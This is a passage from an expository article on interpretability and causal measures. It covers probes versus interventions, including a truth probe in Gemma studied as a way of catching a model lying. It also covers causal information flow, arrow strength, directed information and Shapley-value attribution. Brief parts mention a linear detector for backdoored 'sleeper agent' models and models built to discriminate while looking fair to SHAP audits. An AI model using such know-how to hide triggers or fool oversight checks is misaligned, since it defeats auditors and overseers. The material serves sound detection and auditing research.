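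| Final | Above 90% | No change in the answer | Above 90% | Gives the other image's count |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that, in the middle layers, attention is still moving signals from the object tokens to the summary token. Overwriting the summary token at that stage makes little difference because later layers will add to it, but overwriting an object token changes what those layers add. By the final layers this transfer is over, so even if the count is easy to read from the object tokens, it can no longer reach the output from them.

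The object tokens in the middle layers must carry some information about the count, because copying the square's token could change the answer only if the token differed between the two images. A linear probe that reads one token at a time may be poorly suited to detecting that difference, or the token may carry only a rough signal. Tests with more objects favor the second explanation. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image into a run with the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. They saw similar patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network. Some patches are also misleading, because patching produces combinations of activations that no real image would produce.

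### Taking a truth probe apart

Probes for truthfulness matter more in practice than probes for phrase boundaries, because developers would like to use them to catch a model lying. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied such a probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly, then asked it whether factual statements were true or false. The probe, a single direction in the activations of layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

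To identify the probe's components, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They first ranked the features using only the probe's weights, by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. They then ranked them by how much a tiny change in each feature would shift the balance between "True" and "False" in the model's output. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have given fewer than one.

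Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted chosen features from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score much more than removing the shared ones did.

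Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features affected the answers, even though the aligned features were active. Removing the 16 most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length and changed 6.1% of answers, whereas removing 16 shared features took away 5.7% of the length and changed 12.1% of answers. Sensitivity to tiny changes was no better a guide on its own. Removing the 16 features that ranked highest on sensitivity changed only 5.4% of answers, probably because the effect of changing a feature slightly doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

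The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The study mainly covers one model, one layer and one task. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the study doesn't show that the probe detected information that doesn't affect the output. It shows that the probe's weights alone don't reliably identify which features cause that effect. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

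### Why a removal test can miss information that a model uses

A large change after a removal is evidence that the model was using something the researcher removed, but a lack of change is harder to interpret. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure, but removing the directions the probes used barely affected accuracy. Blocking a single attention connection, from the closing position to the matching opening bracket, lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

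The network probably does use information about depth and distance, even though removing it from the activations had almost no effect on the output. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the quantities that set attention's targets, and found that the same directions help determine where attention goes.

Redundant copies are one way this can happen. Suppose we change the copied-bit classifier so that it outputs 1 whenever H1 + H2 is at least 1. If X1 is 1, both units are 1, and setting either one to zero leaves a sum of 1 and the same output. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the output depends only on these two units. The researcher would have to remove both to see the output change.

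Even in the original classifier, where only H1 matters, a removal test can go wrong. A probe for X1 could be perfectly accurate while reading only H2. If the researcher removed what the probe had found, the output would stay the same, and the network would seem not to use X1. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, warned of this problem and looked for signs of it in BERT. They divided each 768-number activation in half and estimated how much information the halves contained, separately and together, about a word's depth in its sentence's grammatical structure. One half contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the other 2.6, but together they contained only 2.7 nats, so most of the information was in both halves.

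To fix this, they hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so that the probe couldn't rely on just one copy. They then used the trained probe to edit activations until it indicated a different grammatical structure. For example, "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" can mean that either child had the telescope, so an edit should change a model's answer when it is asked who had it. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, edits made with ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, while edits made with the new probes had larger effects in the expected direction. The new probes were less accurate at reading grammar, so better decoding can't explain the improvement.

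Tucker and colleagues found no such effect in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit shifted their predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. This is better evidence that the models ignored grammar than an ordinary probe could provide, particularly as both gave the same answer to every test sentence.

Amnesic probing also helps with redundancy, because it repeats the removal until linear probes can find no more copies of the information in the activation. It doesn't remove copies in other layers, at other positions in the text, or in a form that linear probes can't read. Barez and colleagues therefore caution that a model may still use the information even if removal leaves its performance unchanged.

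Sometimes the information is mixed with other information instead of being copied. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on both images and text, including BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe restricted to one direction reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction harmed spatial reasoning no more than logic. Removing up to 32 directions did harm spatial reasoning, but it harmed logic at least as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is entangled with more general abilities, so linear methods may not be able to remove it selectively.

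Probing and intervention results sometimes agree. In Chameleon-7B, another model in the same study, the probe was most accurate at the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. Removing it there lowered accuracy on a text-only navigation task by 27.6 percentage points without harming accuracy on a logic task.

### What the information is still good for

Reading H2 is enough to predict the copied-bit classifier's output. A probe can likewise serve as an alarm without any claim about causes. Barez and colleagues describe a study of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

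Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether information can also suggest where to intervene. They trained 100 small networks on the same artificial data, in which a protected attribute influenced two of the three inputs but not the correct answer. Each network had one hidden layer of three units. They trained classifiers on each hidden unit's activations to estimate the flow of information about the protected attribute (bias flow) and about the correct answer (accuracy flow). If an attribute has two equally common values, a classifier that predicts it correctly 90% of the time means the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about it. To get the flow on a connection, they multiplied the flow at the unit by the size of the connection's weight.

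Deleting connections with more bias flow tended to reduce the output's bias more, though the results varied a lot. Venkatesh and colleagues then gradually weakened the connections or units with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On average, this could reduce bias by almost 10 percentage points while lowering accuracy by 2 points. When they chose targets by the opposite ratio, bias went up. Networks trained to predict income from US census data, with sex as the protected attribute, also lost bias faster than accuracy when the researchers targeted high bias flow.

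The measure they used for connections includes the weights, so it isn't purely observational. In the copied-bit classifier, it would correctly assign zero flow to the connection from H2 to the output. Yet on the census data, weakening whole units, which they chose without using the weights, worked better than weakening single connections. Presumably, in a trained network with so few units, an informative unit rarely has no influence on the output.

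The results were less encouraging for a network trained on images of handwritten digits, which had 30 hidden units in five layers of six. Bias and accuracy followed the same trend when the researchers weakened many connections, but the flow on a single connection predicted the effect of deleting it very poorly. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in a network of this size. Language models are far larger, so it would be risky to assume that flow predicts the effect of deleting a single connection in them.

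Venkatesh and colleagues point out that brain surgeons can't try every combination of sites, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and some interventions are irreversible. A measurement that narrows the list is valuable even if it's often wrong. An engineer can undo any change to a neural network, but a large model also has too many possible targets to try them all.

Observation was also enough to find the most effective targets in the truth probe study. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly each feature was active and how closely it aligned with the probe. They used no information about the model's answers to make this selection, yet removing those features changed 17.6% of answers, more than any other set of 16 they compared. However, probe accuracy alone can mislead. In the counting transformer,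 a researcher who relied on it would patch the summary token in the middle layers, see no change, and miss the object tokens that could change the count.

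## When does a measure of information flow also measure causal influence?

Venkatesh and colleagues measured information flow by observation and then deleted connections. The flow was sometimes a good guide to a connection's influence and sometimes a very poor one. Information theory can still be used to study causes, because mutual information can be calculated for any joint distribution, and a researcher can obtain that distribution either by watching a network run or by intervening on it.

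### Causal information flow

Two parts of a system can share information without passing any between them if both got it from a common source. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) calculate the flow of information from the causal model. They also consider injecting random noise at one point and measuring how much of it turns up elsewhere, as hydrologists trace water through a river system with dye. They reject this because flows of information, unlike flows of water, don't add up, so you can't tell from the amount of noise that gets through how much information was flowing before.

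Mutual information can be written as

I(X;Y) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y | x) log₂ [ P(y | x) / Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′) ],

where the denominator is P(y), written out as an average over the values of X. To get the causal information flow from X to Y, Ay and Polani replace every P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)):

I(X → Y) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y | do(x)) log₂ [ P(y | do(x)) / Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | do(x′)) ].

This is the mutual information that an experimenter would measure after setting X at random, with each value as frequent as usual but chosen without regard to anything else in the system. (Causal specificity, the measure Griffiths and colleagues use, is the same idea with the frequencies left to the researcher.)

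In the copied-bit classifier, setting X2 doesn't change the distribution of Y. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore always 1, so the flow from X2 to Y is 0 bits, even though their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Unlike mutual information, the flow has a direction. It is 1 bit from H1 to Y but 0 bits from Y to H1. Ay and Polani proved that if the flow from X to Y is positive, there is a path of causal arrows from X to Y.

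X can affect Y even when the flow from X to Y is zero. Let X and Z again be independent fair coins, and let Y be their exclusive-or, X ⊕ Z, which is 1 only if they differ. Flipping X always flips Y, yet the flow from X to Y is 0 bits, the same as their mutual information. Intervening doesn't help here because the effect of X disappears when we average over Z.

Ay and Polani remedy this by holding Z fixed with a second intervention, which adds do(z) to each term that depends on Z. Y equals X when Z is 0 and is the opposite of X when Z is 1. In both cases X determines Y, so the flow with Z held fixed, I(X → Y | do(Z)), is 1 bit.

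Holding a variable fixed can give a different result from conditioning on it. One of Ay and Polani's examples has nearly the same structure as the copied-bit classifier, where I(H1;Y | H2) = 0. If an experimenter holds H2 fixed, H1 still follows the coin and Y still follows H1, so the flow from H1 to Y is 1 bit. Ay and Polani then change the output's rule so that it copies H1 when the two units agree and is random when they disagree. Without an intervention the units never disagree, so an observer couldn't tell the new network from the old one. Yet the flow from H1 with H2 held fixed drops to ¾ log₂ (4/3), or about 0.31 bits, because H2 now partly determines whether H1 controls the output.

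### The strength of an arrow

Holding a variable fixed can also hide a cause. Suppose X is a copy of Z instead of a separate coin, so their exclusive-or is always 0. Fixing Z now fixes X too, so X cannot vary and the flow from X to Y is 0 bits. But X is still a cause of Y, because without the arrow from X, Y could not be 0 for both values of Z.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, raise this objection and propose a measure for arrows in place of variables. They want it to satisfy five postulates:

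1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the observed distribution must still fit the causal graph after someone removes those arrows.
2. If the graph consists only of X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
3. The strength of X → Y depends only on the rule for Y and on the joint distribution of Y's direct causes.
4. The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
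5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Causal information flow violates the first postulate for two independent coins. The flow from X alone is 0, but removing the arrow X → Y from the graph would imply that X and Y are independent given Z, which they aren't. Measuring the flow with Z held fixed violates the third postulate, because the result depends on whether Z causes X or X causes Z, which shouldn't affect the strength of the arrow from X to Y. Janzing and colleagues don't insist that every reasonable measure satisfy all five postulates, and the third is disputable if the aim is to explain an output from start to finish.

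Their measure treats an arrow as a wire. They cut the wire from X to Y and feed the loose end an independent copy of X, meaning a random value with the same distribution as X but no connection to it. Y's other causes still send their real values. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the joint distribution before the cut, P, and the one after it, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(x, y, z) / Q(x, y, z) ].

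The strength is zero only if the cut doesn't change the distribution. If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent coins, X and Z, there are four equally likely combinations of X, Y and Z before the cut. Afterwards Y is unrelated to the real X and Z, so there are eight equally likely combinations. The probability of each original combination drops from 1/4 to 1/8, so the strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If X instead copies Z, the cut raises the number of combinations from two to four, and the strength is again 1 bit.

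The table compares the measures. The "other variable" is X1 for X2, the other hidden unit for H1 and H2, and Z for the exclusive-or.

| Possible cause of Y | Mutual information | Mutual information given the other variable | Causal flow | Causal flow with the other variable held fixed | Strength of the arrow to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
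| H2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X in exclusive-or, independent coins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X in exclusive-or, X copies Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Janzing and colleagues proved that, if Y has two direct causes X and Z, the strength of X → Y equals I(X;Y | Z) plus a term that is never negative. This term is zero if X and Z are independent, so someone who knows the graph can then measure the arrow's strength without intervening. If X and Z are correlated, I(X;Y | Z) may be lower than the strength. For H1, it is 0 although the strength is 1 bit.

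Like deleting units one at a time, cutting arrows one at a time can miss redundant causes. In one of Janzing and colleagues' examples, a decoder receives several copies of a bit and outputs the majority value. Each wire to the decoder has zero strength, but all of them together have a strength of 1 bit. The measure also doesn't account for what happens downstream of an arrow. In the copied-bit classifier, the arrow from X1 to H2 has a strength of 1 bit, although H2 has no effect on the output.

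Both causal flow and arrow strength depend on how often the cause takes each of its values. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrate this with a lottery. Winning has a huge effect on how much someone spends, but so few people win that the lottery has almost no effect on spending when measured in bits. Similarly, if a hidden trigger in a language model appeared in one prompt in a million, the flow from the trigger to the output could be at most about 0.00002 bits, even if the trigger completely changed the output.

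Schamberg and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a single value x by the relative entropy between the distribution of Y after do(x) and the average distribution of Y when interventions set X to each value at its usual frequency. For the rare trigger, this measure could be as high as 20 bits. Its average over all values of X is Ay and Polani's causal flow, so a researcher who reports only the flow may miss a large effect of a rare value.

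### Directed information

Directed information comes from the study of communication. When a sender transmits symbols over a noisy channel and the receiver's output is fed back, that output affects what the sender transmits next. The mutual information between everything sent and everything received then includes influence in both directions. James Massey defined directed information in 1990 to capture only the influence from sender to receiver.

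In *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, Raginsky (2011) expresses directed information in terms of interventions. The directed information from X to Y is the relative entropy between P(X | y) and P(X | do(y)), averaged over the values of Y. If Y has no effect on X, then P(X | do(y)) is just P(X), and the directed information equals the full mutual information. If the whole dependence comes from Y's effect on X, the two distributions are the same and the directed information is zero. Directed information therefore excludes the dependence due to Y's effect on X and keeps the rest.

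The rest can also include dependence that doesn't run from X to Y. Raginsky calculates that for two effects of a common cause, the directed information in each direction equals their full mutual information. In the copied-bit classifier, it is 1 bit both from H2 to Y and from Y to H2, although neither affects the other. A large value from H2 to Y is therefore poor evidence that H2 influences the output.

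The backward value, from Y to H1, is more useful. It is 0, which means that P(Y | H1) equals P(Y | do(H1)). Whenever these distributions are equal, we can substitute one for the other in Ay and Polani's formula, so the causal flow equals the mutual information. Ay and Polani showed that the causal flow and mutual information are also equal in any Markov chain, so the information that a whole layer of a network carries about the output equals the layer's causal flow to the output. The two quantities can differ when we divide the layer into units, because several units may depend on the same earlier variable.

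Sometimes an observer can correct for the common cause. If Z contains no effects of X, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

with the sum running over the values of Z, exactly when the directed information from Y to X given Z is zero. This is Raginsky's version of Pearl's "back-door criterion". In the copied-bit classifier, it lets an observer who knows the causal graph work out that X2 has no effect, using X1 as Z. For H1, the formula needs the probability of Y when H1 is 1 and X1 is 0, which never happens without an intervention. As Janzing and colleagues point out, observation can't supply probabilities for combinations that never occur, even if the causal graph is known.

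Measures for time series have a related weakness. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two bits start with opposite values and copy each other at every step. Each bit therefore flips every time, and an observer can predict it perfectly from its own past. Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between time series, measures only how much one series' past helps predict the other beyond what the other's own past already predicts. It is therefore 0 here, although the causal flow is 1 bit. If each bit instead flipped by itself, the observations would be the same but the causal flow would be 0.

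Janzing and colleagues consider this example a somewhat unfair test of transfer entropy, since no amount of observation could reveal the copying. They therefore make the copying slightly unreliable, so that an observer with enough data can detect it. Transfer entropy is still far too low. With a 1% error rate, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.06 bits and a causal strength of 0.92 bits. They add that directed information between time series has the same problem, because it also conditions on the past of the affected series.

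### Explanation trees

Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, use causal flow to choose which variables belong in an explanation. A causal Bayesian network is a causal model that gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. The user specifies an outcome to explain, such as a patient's recovery, and anything else known about the case. The algorithm then builds a tree:

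1. It puts the variable with the largest causal flow to the outcome at the root.
2. It adds a branch for each value of that variable and sets the variable to that value by intervention.
3. On each branch, it looks for the variable with the largest remaining flow, and it stops when no flow reaches a threshold.
4. It labels the end of each branch with the logarithm of P(outcome | do(the values on the branch)) / P(outcome), both calculated given the known facts.

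A positive label means that setting those values would make the outcome more likely.

In one of their examples, 70% of men recover without a drug and 60% with it, while for women the figures are 30% and 20%. The drug lowers the chance of recovery for both sexes, but three-quarters of the men take it and only a quarter of the women do, so half of all the patients who recover are men who took the drug. A method that looks for the most probable circumstances of a recovery therefore gives being a man who took the drug as the explanation, as does an older, noncausal kind of explanation tree. The causal tree gives its highest label to men without the drug, since setting those values would raise the recovery rate from 45% to 70%.

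Another example explains an abnormal chest X-ray. Both kinds of tree begin with lung cancer. If the patient has no lung cancer, the noncausal tree continues with shortness of breath and then bronchitis, neither of which causes abnormal X-rays in the model. The causal tree continues with tuberculosis, which does cause them.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the method on only three small networks and judged the results by whether they were sensible. Because the method uses causal flow, it also shares that measure's weakness with the exclusive-or. Neither coin alone has any causal flow to the outcome, so with any threshold above zero the algorithm would stop before choosing a root.

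### Generative causal explanations

An explanation tree needs a causal graph of the variables it mentions, and nobody has such a graph for the pixels of a photograph. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by learning new variables whose causal graph they can choose. They train a second network, the generator, to turn a short list of numbers, called latent factors, into an image. One group of factors, R, is meant to affect the classifier's output Y. The other group, S, covers whatever else varies among the images. The training objective favors images that resemble the real ones and a large causal flow from R to Y.

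In their causal graph, R and S both point to the image, and the image points to Y. The method draws all the factors independently at random, so R has no causes and no connection to S. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use this to prove that the causal flow from R to Y equals I(R;Y):

1. By one of Pearl's rules, P(Y | do(R)) = P(Y | R) if R and Y would be independent after deleting every arrow that leaves R.
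2. The only arrow that leaves R goes to the image, and no arrow enters R. Deleting that one arrow cuts R off from everything else, so the condition holds.
3. P(Y | R) can therefore replace P(Y | do(R)) throughout the formula for causal flow, which turns the denominator into P(Y).
4. The result is the formula for I(R;Y).

This works because a random number generator sets R independently of everything else, so each draw is already an intervention. To estimate the flow, the researchers only have to draw factors, generate images and record the classifier's outputs.

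O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first explained a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using one factor in R and seven in S. Changing the R factor altered the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 and changed the classifier's output. Changing the S factors altered features such as thickness and slant but not the output. A second classifier sorted pictures of clothes into T-shirts, dresses and coats. The flow to its output was large from the R factors and small from the S factors, as training had rewarded. In a more demanding test, they encoded images held out from training as lists of factors, replaced one factor in each with a random value and gave the classifier the regenerated images. Its accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced an R factor and hardly at all when they replaced an S factor.

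The proof fails if R and S have a common cause. Suppose a hidden variable W influences both, and the classifier responds only to S. Deleting the arrow from R to the image no longer cuts R off from Y, because a path still runs from R back to W and then forward through S. If R and S are bits that agree 90% of the time and Y equals S, then R, like X2 in the copied-bit classifier, carries information about Y without affecting it, and training that maximized I(R;Y) would still reward R.

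Drawing the factors independently rules this out for generated images, but it doesn't remove correlations from the real ones. Suppose nearly all the coats in a dataset are dark and the classifier uses only the sleeves. A generator with separate factors for sleeves and darkness would produce many pale coats, which training would penalize as unrealistic. It could avoid the penalty by using one factor that changes both. This factor would affect the classifier's output, but someone watching the images change couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to the sleeves or the darkness.

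O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that their causal interpretation depends on their modeling decisions, and that "mutual information is in general a correlational, not causal, metric". They suggest that training could enforce independence among the factors more strongly. They would also like to allow factors that influence one another, and expect that sampling could still estimate the causal flow, but that learning the causal structure among the factors would be harder.

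## What does it mean to change one input feature when features are correlated?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could draw their latent factors independently, but the inputs to a credit or medical model describe real people and are already correlated. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high expenses. To measure how much an applicant's income contributed to a score, a researcher has to compare that score with one computed without the income, and decide how to treat the applicant's expenses in the comparison.

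### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one input among that input's features. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for cooperating players to share a payoff. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the model's output minus its average output. We start out knowing none of the features, learn them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected output when we learn it. That change depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. If v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in the set S, and there are n features, then feature j receives

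φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

This is the only division that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the payoff, players who always contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in the two games.

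However, Shapley's formula doesn't define v. A model with two inputs can't run on one, so something has to stand in for the missing value. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP software made the method popular, proposed the conditional expectation in 2017. It averages the output over cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal expectation instead keeps the known values and draws the missing ones from the whole population, whatever the known values are:

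v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The two are equal if the features are independent. In the copied-bit classifier they aren't. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to share between X1 and X2. Once we know X1, the expected output is 1 by either definition. The definitions differ only when we know X2 alone. X1 is 1 in 90% of the cases where X2 is 1, so the conditional v({2}) is 0.9. In the whole population X1 is 1 half the time, so the marginal v({2}) is 0.5. Conditioning gives

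φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3,
φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2,

and the marginal expectation gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5,
φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

So conditioning gives two-fifths of the credit to an input that the network never uses. Shapley's third condition doesn't prevent this because it applies to v, not to the network. Learning X2 changes the conditional v.

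### Intervening on the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues, in their paper on feature relevance, argue that the marginal expectation is the right one because it is what an intervention produces. Since an intervention on the inputs in S changes only the numbers entered into the algorithm and not the applicant, the inputs outside S keep their ordinary distribution, including any correlations among themselves, and

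E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

SHAP already computed something close to this. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by treating the features as independent, which yields marginal expectations. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should use these marginal expectations rather than the conditional ones they were meant to approximate. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

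### Intervening in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also define v with the do-operator, but they intervene on the applicant's true properties. A change in income would then also change expenses, as in Strobel and colleagues' loan example, so the result depends on why the features are correlated. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecasts and so gives the same forecasts as the model, although only the model can predict the weather.

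In the copied-bit classifier, suppose that X2 causes X1 in the world. Setting X2 to 1 then makes X1 equal 1 in 90% of cases, so v({2}) is 0.9 and X2 gets a credit of 0.2. If X1 causes X2 instead, or if both have a common cause, setting X2 has no effect on X1, and its credit is 0. The network and the data are the same in all three cases.

| Version of v | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
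| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Marginal (intervening on inputs) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if they have a common cause | 0.5 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues divide each causal Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. When X2 causes X1, all of X2's credit is indirect. Marginal values have no indirect part, which they consider a serious defect. In their example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone. The temperature is 13 degrees Celsius on two days, one in fall and one in winter. The marginal values are the same for both predictions, although 13 degrees is cool for fall and warm for winter.

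A related method counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X2 causes X1, it gives X2 a credit of 0.4 and X1 only 0.1. Heskes and colleagues object that the method is too sensitive to the assumed graph. For example, if a network outputs the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins and the output is 1, each coin ordinarily gets a credit of ¼. If we add a causal arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the credits change to 0 for the first coin and ½ for the second.

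Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, while another variant, the do-Shapley value, explains the real outcome the model predicts. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) points out this difference and proposes a method that assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph, then adds up the credit for the arrows leaving each feature.

All these methods need a causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm that learns one from the data. That can't always work, because different graphs can produce the same data. In our example, "X1 causes X2" and "X2 causes X1" can do so, but X2's credit is 0 under one graph and 0.2 under the other.

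Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that, for two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of the causal values for the two possible causal directions. When causes are placed before effects, X1 and X2 get credits of 0.5 and 0 if X1 causes X2, and 0.1 and 0.4 if X2 causes X1. These average to the conditional values, 0.3 and 0.2. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions. The exact match depends on placing causes first, since the values that Heskes and colleagues prefer would average 0.4 and 0.1. The criticism holds without the match, because when two features are correlated only through a common cause, conditioning on either shifts the other but intervening on either does not.

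### The trouble with each choice

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22.

Conditional values require estimating the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. They also depend on which features the data table includes. If the table contained X2 twice, X1's credit would drop from 0.3 to about 0.23, and the two copies of X2 would together get about 0.27, although the network's outputs would be the same. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore disagree merely because one included a redundant variable.

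Giving credit to an unused feature is sometimes reasonable, though. A lender's model may never receive an applicant's race but rely on the applicant's neighborhood, which can be a close proxy for race. Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers want an explanation to reveal this kind of indirect influence, but marginal values always give race zero credit here.

Computing marginal values involves running the model on inputs that are rare or impossible. If a table contains two numbers and their product, drawing the product separately almost always gives a value that doesn't match the two numbers. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's license. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

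Suppose that X2 always equaled X1. A network that outputs X1 and a network that outputs X2 would then agree on every input that occurs, but marginal Shapley values would give all the credit to X1 in the first network and to X2 in the second. An interventionist would call this correct, for the same reason that H1 and H2 deserve different explanations. A critic would answer that the networks differ only on inputs that never occur.

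The critic's point matters in practice because someone can exploit the problem to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates. SHAP's explanations therefore made the models look fair. An auditor who relies on marginal values should at least check how the model behaves on real applicants.

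Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way. They intervene on the inputs but average only over results that fall in a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ].

In practice, a second classifier can learn to recognize Z. This prevents the trick that Slack and others used, because behavior outside Z no longer affects the explanation. But the explanation then depends on which inputs Z includes. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5% of the copied-bit classifier's data. If Z includes them, X2 gets no credit. If Z excludes them, setting X2 to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted input, so v({2}) is 1 and X2 gets 0.25, which is more than conditioning gives it. When two features are so closely correlated that neither can realistically change alone, restricting the inputs removes the comparison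 needed to separate their effects.

Averaging causes another problem even when features are independent. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) warns that a causal Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For instance, let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins, and let a model output 0 for (0, 0), 3 for (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). At (1, 1), learning X2 before X1 raises the expected output from 1 to 1.5, and learning it after X1 lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0. The Shapley value of X2 is therefore zero, but changing X2 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't claim that such cancellation is common.

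### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. They suggest that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, and they tested each on a task that seemed to suit it.

The first task used a model that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because the model was linear on the scale they measured. In a linear model with coefficients βⱼ and average inputs μⱼ, the marginal Shapley value is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), and setting xⱼ to its average lowers the output by exactly that amount. The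 experiment also changed only the model's inputs, not the applicants' actual circumstances, so it doesn't settle what advice to give a rejected applicant.

The second task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, but simulated the drug response from 40 of the genes so they would know which ones affected it. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditioning spreads credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. Switching to a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes also improved the marginal ranking.

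So the less causal measure was better at finding causes. This makes sense because the aim was to list candidates for further experiments, and a gene correlated with a useful predictor is a reasonable candidate. However, the ranking doesn't identify which gene in a correlated group is the cause.

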